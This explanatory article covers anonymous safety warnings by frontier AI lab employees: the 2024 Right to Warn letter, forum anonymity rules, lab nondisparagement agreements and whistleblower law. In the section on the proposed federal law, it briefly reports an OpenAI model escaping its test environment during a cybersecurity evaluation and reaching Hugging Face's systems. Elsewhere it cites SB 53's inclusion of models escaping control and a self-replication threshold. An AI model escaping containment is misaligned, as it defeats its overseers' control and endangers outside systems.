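# Anonymous and pseudonymous safety warnings by frontier AI lab employees

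## Anonymous posts by AI lab staff and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

Some current and former employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), publish criticism of the labs and warnings about safety without giving their names. They post on forums and personal sites, sign open letters anonymously, or talk to reporters who agree not to name them. The forum posts go back to at least 2023. The most prominent case is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 in which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let them speak about risk. Six of the 13 signed as "Anonymous".

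LessWrong and the EA Forum are the most important forums for anonymous posts by AI lab staff. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning and has long hosted discussion of the dangers of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

### Who knows the writer's name

An anonymous post carries no name or lasting identity, so readers cannot connect it with anything else the same person has written. On a forum, the writer usually needs what an EA Forum essay, *The ethics of posting*, calls a burner account, which the user opens for a single purpose and then abandons, and which gains little or no reputation. *The ethics of posting* reserves the word "anonymous" for posts that nobody can trace to any identity, and adds that the forum mostly has no such posts.

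That stricter sense matters because the people who run a site often know more than its readers do. In a 2026 post titled *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, a LessWrong administrator listed what the site keeps on its users, including email addresses, former display names, details passed on by a Google or Facebook login, private messages, drafts, earlier revisions of published posts and voting history. Users generally cannot have any of it deleted, and the administrator warned them not to trust the site with highly sensitive information. Under LessWrong's privacy policy, users accept that public authorities may require the operator to hand over personal data. A writer who registers with a new email address reveals less to the operator than one who posts from an old account or drafts the post in one.

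A pseudonymous post appears under an invented name that the writer keeps over time. Readers do not know who the writer is, but they can check how the account's earlier posts have held up. The site's operators hold the same kinds of data as they do for a burner account, but more of it.

Readers of a letter typically learn an anonymous signer's employer and whether the signer still works there. An organiser presumably knows the name, and the named signers stake some of their credibility on the unnamed ones being real. How the organisers of the Right to Warn letter checked that anonymous signers were real is not public. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* is a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. It identifies two organisers, the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, and says that Lawrence Lessig of Harvard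 represented the group as a lawyer without charge. It adds that little is known about how the coalition formed.

A confidential source tells the reporter who they are, so the reporter can check their job and press for documents. Readers get a description such as "a current employee" and rely on the reporter's word that it is accurate. In exchange, the source gives up control over the wording and over what the story includes.

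### What the two forums allow

The EA Forum has the fuller written rules. *Guide to norms on the Forum*, by Lizka, allows pseudonymous accounts and lets one person have several. Users may not impersonate anyone, vote on the same post or comment from multiple accounts, or repeat one view from several accounts. The forum permits throwaway accounts but discourages "creating throwaway accounts routinely".

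The guide forbids doxing, which it defines as "revealing someone's real name if they prefer anonymity", whether the person is "anonymous on the Forum or elsewhere on the internet". Moderators can see the IP address behind a post. They promise never to share it, and to look at it only if they have strong reason to suspect ban evasion or similar abuse, or in cases of severe safety concern. However, if they ban someone, they reserve the right to explain why publicly, "even if that threatens a user's anonymity".

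The EA Forum's *An update to our policies on revealing personal information* also announced that moderators would reply to anonymous posts that accuse someone without evidence or corroboration. The replies would remind readers that anyone could have written the post and that it deserves "a healthy amount of skepticism". An employee who anonymously posts a serious accusation without supporting documents should expect such a reply.

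LessWrong has fewer written rules. Its guide for new users includes two about extra accounts: "Don't make sock puppet accounts to upvote your other accounts" and "Don't make new accounts to evade moderator action". A second account for a sensitive post breaks neither. According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderation beyond a few hard rules "tends to happen via case-law", meaning moderators decide each situation as it comes up and write out their reasons.

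Pseudonymous writers' protection against exposure on LessWrong seems to rest on the moderators' past decisions. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Pseudonymity and Accusations*, looked for a rule against doxing in the site's documentation and found none. He did find a recent decision, in a dispute unrelated to AI labs, in which the moderators banned a commenter for a week "for attempted doxing" and deleted every comment that gave real names.

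LessWrong's moderators review every first post and comment before it goes live, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. The EA Forum normally keeps a first post off its front page until an administrator has checked it. An employee who posts an urgent warning from a new anonymous account therefore depends on a moderator who knows no more about the writer than anyone else does.

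### The letter of 4 June 2024

The 2024 Right to Warn letter says that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. It says they have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and the signers did not believe that special corporate structures would change that. The letter concludes that, so long as governments do not effectively oversee the companies, current and former employees are among "the few people who can hold them accountable ...".

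The Right to Warn letter says, however, that these employees cannot easily speak out, because broad confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies that may be failing to address them. It adds that ordinary whistleblower protection does not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. Some signers also feared retaliation.

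The argument weakens as outside oversight grows. Employees have seen things nobody else has, which is a good reason to let them talk, but it does not make what they say correct.

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit", such as shares an employee has already earned. (The press had reported weeks earlier that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing their equity.)
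2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
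4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The New York Times was the first to publicise the letter, according to a VentureBeat report from the same day. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Signers who still worked at a frontier lab were less likely to give their names than those who had left. Eleven of the 13 signers came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Ziegler. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer then employed at a frontier lab. Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, also gave his name. The sample is small and self-selected, but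 the split between current and former OpenAI employees is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Signing does not seem to have limited the careers of the named signers much, at least for those whose later careers are known. AIWI records that Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team, and that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. How signing affected the careers of the six who stayed anonymous is unknown.

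The Right to Warn letter described no incident and contained no leaked documents, so its unnamed signatures were easier to accept than an anonymous post usually is. Readers had to believe only that some people at OpenAI agreed with a text whose reasoning anyone could follow, and former colleagues had signed it by name.

### The anonymous process, and the duty to try it first

The second principle is the most technical of the four. Saunders later explained his interpretation of it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, using examples from an imaginary firm, AICorp. His general rule was that employees should not have to trust the company to handle a concern properly by itself.

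In the good version, an AICorp employee files an anonymous concern that goes simultaneously to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and a technically trained employee of a government body with expertise but no regulatory power. No single recipient can bury the report because the others have it too. In the bad version, AICorp runs a whistleblower phone line to one board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing matter quiet. Saunders also gave an example of misuse by an employee, who uses the form to submit intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it will leak.

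Neither the signers nor Saunders defined "verifiably". Given the phone line, it most naturally means that employees should be able to check for themselves that the recipient cannot identify them, so a promise of confidentiality would not be enough. Saunders also wanted the independent organisation to have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. A named organisation would then be warning the public on the basis of anonymous reports.

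In the fourth principle, the signers accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, "concerns should be raised through such a process initially". Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public. In Saunders's good example, AICorp has 30 days to respond to a report. An employee called Eve waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In his bad example, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

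The word "adequate" is important, but the signers did not say who should judge whether a process meets that standard. Saunders partly addressed this by asking companies not to retaliate against employees who criticise the process or publicly claim that it has failed. A company may well disagree with an employee who says it has failed.

### Company channels since the letter

In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. Her statement did not address the four principles, but she pointed to a Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI had set up in late May and to an Integrity Line through which employees could raise concerns anonymously at any hour. According to AIWI, the line had been running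 since April 2024, before OpenAI staff asked for an anonymous channel. A company hotline alone does not meet the second principle, which also calls for a route to regulators and to an independent body. Google did not answer reporters' requests for comment.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In it, OpenAI prohibits retaliation and acknowledges that employees may report to government agencies. The company expanded the policy in January 2026. But AIWI's reviewers found serious gaps. They said that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding, and that it is unclear how separate the people who handle reports are from the legal department, human resources and the executives.

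Other companies were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 AIWI and more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project, Lessig and Russell, launched a campaign in Washington calling for publication. The launch statement, AIWI's *AI Companies*, set out two levels. At the first, a company publishes its whole policy, including who can report, what they can report and how it investigates. At the second, it also regularly publishes results, such as how many reports it received and resolved. AIWI argued from its own research that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' internal systems. A press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German member of the coalition, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing. One company, which The Information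 did not identify, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic moved furthest in response. It already had three internal channels, described in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that in November 2025 Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more.

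Anthropic then published a policy covering suspected breaches of the RSP. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and AIWI noted that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel. Other misconduct, including legal violations unrelated to the RSP, falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. An employee worried about a danger the RSP does not address would learn little from the published text.

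As of January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's case study. The case study drew on that month's edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index also scored companies on whether they state that their confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7 each, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.

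## What contracts and whistleblower law allow staff to say

An employee who has promised to keep internal information secret breaks that promise by posting it on LessWrong, even anonymously or under a pseudonym. Hiding their name makes the promise harder for the company to enforce, and they may face no consequences if the company never identifies them. If it does, they have no better legal defence than someone who posted under their own name.

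The contracts that matter most are confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements. A confidentiality agreement forbids sharing a company's non-public information, whether or not it is flattering. Staff typically sign one when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. At frontier labs, nondisparagement agreements have mostly bound people who signed exit papers. Current employees can therefore usually criticise their employer using public information without breaking a contract, although in nearly every US state the employer may still fire them for it.

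Confidentiality probably keeps more criticism out of public view. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed the main pressures against criticising labs over safety. The commenter put confidentiality agreements first because they cover anything a person observed inside the company. The list also included informal pressures, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

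### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that it banned them for life from criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares or similar units), probably worth millions of dollars.

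Even employees who had read their contracts carefully might not have expected the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, an EA Forum post, they knew they would have to sign a "general release" when they left, which normally means that the two sides give up legal claims against each other. OpenAI's release also barred them from disparaging the company, recruiting its staff or disclosing the release itself, and it required them to settle disputes through arbitration. Departing employees had 60 days to sign or lose their equity units. OpenAI could also exclude them from the annual events that were their only chance to sell those units.

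A signer who broke the terms became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", according to the clauses reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Signers could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for a lack of criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated on LessWrong that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. Refusing left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still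 limited what he could reveal about the company.

On 23 May, within a week of the Vox article, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop the nondisparagement language from its exit papers and to release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to Quartz, OpenAI also said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. If so, the agreement relied entirely on fear of a penalty that OpenAI never imposed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the equity threat, but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested otherwise, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat.

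The release left some questions open:

- **Mutual agreements.** OpenAI did not say who had one. Jacob Hilton, a former employee and one of the letter's named signers, guessed that the exception covered mainly the OpenAI staff who had left to found Anthropic, and perhaps a few other senior people.
- **The form of the release.** Some former staff received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Others received a release from only the nondisparagement and recruitment clauses. The METR commenter noted that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear. Another former employee realised that the release had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning it, and asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything publicly.
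- **Share sales.** An employee may keep their units but be unable to sell them. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had not clarified whether it would exclude critics from sales. When senators asked about this in July 2024, OpenAI replied only that it would not cancel vested equity.

### The dispute over Anthropic's agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged on the site that Anthropic had also used concealed nondisparagement agreements. Citing private information he could not share, he wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

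Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included standard nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US, but had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

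Habryka rejected the word "unclear", saying that the agreements he had seen explicitly forbade signers from mentioning them. A former employee who left in 2022 confirmed that their own agreement did the same, and said that Anthropic had now released them from it entirely. Anthropic then wrote that it was not claiming it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement.

Habryka was therefore right that concealed agreements existed. But the financial pressure was weaker than at OpenAI, because people who refused to sign gave up a severance offer, while those at OpenAI risked losing pay they had already earned. One commenter, who ran a startup, added that severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained nondisparagement and secrecy clauses. The number of Anthropic staff who signed remains unknown. McCandlish's promise covered only safety concerns,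 so it was less clear whether former staff could criticise the company about anything else.

During the dispute, one reader also asked Habryka whether his source had broken a contract, arguing that people should keep such promises even to a company they oppose. Habryka called the question reasonable, but thought it mattered that Anthropic had lifted the agreement as soon as it learned of it. A source under such an agreement would still have broken it by speaking, and could not have been sure that Anthropic would lift it.

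### One concern, written three ways

Saunders sorted the information employees might disclose into classes. The least sensitive is public information about the company and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. Confidential information is anything non-public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Within confidential information, he singled out intellectual property and trade secrets, meaning information about how the company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them.

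The letter's principles would let employees publish any information relevant to a risk except trade secrets, which would go through the anonymous process first. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is stricter because it covers both trade secrets and other non-public information.

Suppose an employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities believes that their company released one too early. Using only public facts and opinion, they could write:

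> The company promised to finish its biological weapons tests before every release. Its report on the new model gives no results for two of them. I think the company should have waited.

A warning that anyone could have written from the company's publications breaks no confidentiality agreement. It would break a nondisparagement agreement if the writer had signed one. The company could also fire a current employee for it. A pseudonym is most useful for this kind of warning because it can protect the writer's job without hiding a breach of contract. Adding "I work there and I know this is true" is risky, however, because it may reveal that the tests missing from the publications were unfinished and not merely unpublished.

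With confidential information, the post is more persuasive:

> Two of the biological weapons tests were still running when the model came out. The testing team had asked for three more weeks, and managers refused.

A two-sentence warning that contains nothing a competitor could build with can still break a typical confidentiality agreement. The company could fire the writer and sue for damages. OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. The same warning may have legal protection if it is sent to a regulator.

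In a third version, the employee adds the training data and method that made the model so much better at biology. The company could then sue over trade secrets as well as breach of contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect a forum post. The employee would do better to leave these details out, because readers can understand that the company skipped tests without knowing how it trained the model.

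### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger to specified recipients. An employee can therefore be protected for telling a regulator something but not for telling the public, as under California's law for AI developers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes someone on a dangerous-capabilities team, but might not include an engineer who happens to find a problem while building a product. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

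A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

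The second is that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which is often easier to show. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. In the example above, the tester might struggle to show that the early release could kill 50 people. If the company had promised in its published framework to complete the tests, the tester could instead report that it broke that promise.

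To be protected under SB 53, a report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate against the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Forums and reporters are not among the permitted recipients, so the law does not protect a public post, signed or unsigned.

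Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for anyone accused in the report. This gives employees more than a forum post would, which cannot oblige the company to investigate. However, as with OpenAI's Integrity Line, the reports go only to the company.

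An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This favours the employee considerably, but they will usually have to reveal their identity to sue.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed SB 53's secure reporting channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The narrow definition of a covered employee is a serious flaw, because the people who discover a danger are not always those whose job is to look for it. Employees outside that definition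 still have some protection under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of law to the government. That should include violations of SB 53.

New York law protects reports of a wider range of dangers than the laws of most states, which protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, so these reports also go to an authority (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

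### The proposed federal law

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would cover disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

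In mid-2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under SB 53, they might have had to show a risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage, unless the company had broken its published framework. Under the federal bill, a smaller danger would be enough, as long as it was substantial and specific.

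LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employer as recipients of protected warnings. The bill would not protect a public forum post. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

The bill had not become law as of late 2026. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and was still there in June. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes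 on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

Congress could also weaken state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections survived.

### Reports and public posts in the European Union

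EU law gives more protection to people who go public. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report internally or directly to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office has offered a tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

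The directive also protects employees who go public, usually after they have reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly. An anonymous writer who meets these conditions keeps this protection if the company later identifies them.

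EU law can therefore protect a forum post, even one that contains confidential information, if the writer had reasonable grounds to think that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. A post about a danger that breaks no rule would not qualify. But most frontier lab employees work in the United States, where they may find it hard to rely on European employment protections, and Google DeepMind's London staff fall under British law.

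### US securities and labor rules

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. According to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive financial rewards for whistleblowing.

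The rule covers communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, not public statements. An employee could use it if they think their company misled investors about its safety testing, but not if they only think the tests were inadequate.

Labor law can protect a public post, but usually only if the post is about working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, other than supervisors and managers, the right to act together over their pay and conditions, which can include speaking publicly. In a 2023 case, McLaren Macomb, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer may not even offer a severance agreement whose confidentiality and nondisparagement terms broadly restrict these rights. The board's membership changes with the presidency and it often reverses itself, so anyone relying on the ruling would need to check that it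 still stands. A post on behalf of several colleagues saying that managers made the testing team work through the night to meet a launch date would have a reasonable claim to protection, and a much stronger one than a post saying only that the model was unsafe.

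## How readers judge an insider they cannot identify

Readers of an anonymous warning about a frontier lab cannot check whether the writer works there or what the writer has seen. They also cannot tell what the writer stands to gain. The writer might own shares in the company, work for a competitor, or have just lost an argument with a manager.

A post's value depends more on who wrote it when readers cannot check its claims. Mathematicians accepted a proof in combinatorics from an anonymous user of 4chan, an internet message board, because anyone with the training could check each step. Readers can check a post that argues from public facts in much the same way, but when a post reports what happened in a meeting, they have only the writer's word for it.

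### How a detail changes the odds

A reader might, for example, think there is a 30% chance that a post's writer works at the lab it criticises, which is odds of 3 to 7. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies those odds by how many times more likely an insider is than an outsider to produce a given piece of evidence.

- **A specific detail**, such as the testing team asking for three more weeks and managers refusing, might be ten times likelier from an insider. The odds become 30 to 7, or about 81%.
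- **A generic remark**, such as managers caring more about launch dates than safety, might be only 1.25 times likelier. The odds become 3.75 to 7, or about 35%.

Adding more generic remarks does little to show that the writer is an insider, because an outsider who has read enough to make one of them could make ten. If the ten were independent, they would multiply the odds by about nine, almost as much as the single detail does.

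A warning is more convincing as the work of a lab employee when it includes details that outsiders could not easily have known, but a confidentiality agreement probably covers those details. A writer who keeps to their contract will therefore tend to sound like a well-informed outsider.

Even a factor of ten is too high for most readers, because an outsider can invent a plausible detail and they will not be able to tell. Colleagues will, but they are also the people most likely to guess who wrote the post. A reader who is 81% sure that the writer works at the lab still does not know whether the writer was on the testing team or heard the story secondhand.

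### AnonResearcherMajorAILab

In September 2023 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether to pause AI development. One of the last contributors posted as AnonResearcherMajorAILab, and readers had little evidence beyond that name of where the author worked.

The author preferred a conditional pause to an immediate ban on systems above a certain level. Under a conditional pause, a company would have to stop improving its models once tests showed they had reached a dangerous level of ability. For example, it might have to stop when a model could complete 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and operating independently, with 80% reliability. It could resume after showing that the danger would not arise. The author argued that a conditional pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study, and that more people would support a rule aimed only at systems that looked dangerous.

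The author also opposed campaigns to build public pressure for a pause, though with less confidence. They worried mainly that labs would put their effort into safety work that looked good to the public instead of more useful work.

Hardly any of this relied on inside facts, so readers could judge the arguments without knowing where the author or the critics worked. In the comments, for example, one critic proposed probabilities of catastrophe with and without a five-year pause. The author calculated that, on those figures, the pause would give people now alive an average of about 2.75 extra years of life and later take away about 2.1. The author conceded that this favoured the pause for anyone who counted only people now alive, and then questioned the figures.

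The author's possible self-interest was harder to weigh. Both conclusions suit the labs, which could keep building for now and would face less public pressure. The argument against public campaigns also relied heavily on the author's belief that the best alignment research, work to make AI systems do what people intend, happens at the labs. An employee might well know better than an outsider whether this is true, but also has more reason to believe it. The author also complained that earlier protests had targeted the most safety-conscious labs, and readers could not tell whether the author worked at one.

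In one comment the author came closer to testimony, listing ways that public pressure could distort safety work inside a company. One was that safety teams "have to self-censor" when they talk to other researchers there, for fear that a well-meaning whistleblower might leak an unpopular opinion and cause a public relations disaster. If so, leaks do harm that outsiders rarely see, because they make safety staff less frank with the colleagues they most need to persuade. But the author did not say whether this had happened on their own team, and readers had no way to find out.

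One commenter replied that it was good to hear that people at the labs took the issue seriously. The commenter apparently believed that the poster worked at a lab because of the account name alone.

### *The Possessed Machines*

*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous essay of about 17,000 words, appeared on its own website in January 2026. The author claimed to have left a frontier lab in early 2024. They used Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, in which a circle of radicals ruins a provincial town, to explain how intelligent and often well-meaning people in the AI industry could cause a catastrophe. They described the staff of competing labs as a "uniparty" with shared beliefs and taboos. Their testimony included an account of meetings where everyone knew that a planned release was risky and nobody was willing to stop it.

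A notice on the website said that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had rewritten a handwritten original sentence by sentence to hide the writer's style. A LessWrong critique, *Problems with “The Possessed Machines”*, set out several reasons to doubt this and the author's account of themselves:

- **The notice came late.** The critic had read the essay on 23 January, when the notice was not there. According to the commenter kaiwilliams, it appeared the next day, after readers had remarked that the prose sounded like AI.
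- **The AI's influence seemed to go beyond the wording.** The critic thought the chapter titles and some short stories in the middle also looked like Claude's work, and counted 31 uses of "genuine" or "genuinely".
- **The history was unclear.** The author claimed to have written the essay in the months after leaving the lab in early 2024, well before Opus 4.5 existed. The website told readers to write to "the editors" without naming any.
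- **Chapters were missing.** Richard_Kennaway noticed that the numbering jumped, for example from 18 to 21.
- **The essay contained no inside information.** Another commenter, Leogao, thought that someone with access only to public writings could plausibly have written it.

Some of this evidence is weak. The author could have revised an old draft in 2026. One reader guessed that the missing chapters would have revealed who the author was. A careful insider might omit chapters for that reason, but someone using a chatbot carelessly could easily leave the same gaps.

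The lack of inside information is more serious. Some readers with experience of the labs also thought the author had misjudged the culture by listing effective altruism among the uniparty's values. They said it was not a major value at the companies they knew. If an outsider were twice as likely as an insider to make that mistake, the mistake would lower the 30% in the earlier example to about 18%.

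Insiders did not agree on the culture either. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, thought the uniparty was a fairly accurate description of the labs, including their safety staff. A lab employee replied that they held versions of most of the opinions the essay called unthinkable, and did not think these were rare among their coworkers. A real insider could therefore have written a description that other insiders did not recognise.

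Many readers valued the essay anyway. The person who posted it on LessWrong disagreed with parts of it but thought criticism of the labs' culture was important and far too rare. Even the critic who called the author untrustworthy found the essay valuable and had recommended it to others.

That position is reasonable for the essay's ideas. The author condemned a "pivotal act", such as using a safe AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones, because it would give one group permanent control over the technology. The critic objected that calling this conclusion monstrous does not show which of the premises is false. Readers can judge both arguments without knowing who the author is. But if the author never worked at a lab, the meetings in the author's story did not happen, and readers should not count them as evidence.

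The website's appearance may also have helped the essay more than it should have. One commenter on the critique thought the site's elegant, bookish design had charmed many people into being too lenient about the arguments. Another said that good design takes effort and so signals that a writer cares about quality, as publishing a book once did, but noted that it can be faked. Others suspected that an AI had built the page as well.

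An AI rewrite can make a post's writer harder to identify by style, but it also removes the individual voice that helps readers believe a real person is behind it. A writer who uses one should say so from the start. The notice about AI rewriting on *The Possessed Machines* came late and looked like an excuse, even if it was true.

### Burner accounts and accusations

Anonymous posts cause the most trouble when they accuse particular people. Users of the EA Forum argued about such posts in early 2023, a few months after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, a major source of funding for effective altruism. Most of them were not lab employees, but a lab employee who posts there faces many of the same readers and objections.

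*The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a short 2023 post, called the accounts a sign that the community was failing at something, because people should be able to say what they believe and stand by it. It accepted that many users might be responding rationally to their situation, but said some had crossed into "actual cowardice".

Commenters disagreed about whether critics had anything to fear. One suspected that people post anonymously because they hear that critics suffer for speaking openly, and that their anonymous posts then convince others the danger is real. Another pointed out that fear of losing a job sounds more respectable than fear of embarrassment, so people with either fear will say they are afraid of losing their job. An employee of Rethink Priorities said the research organisation ignored applicants' forum histories when hiring.

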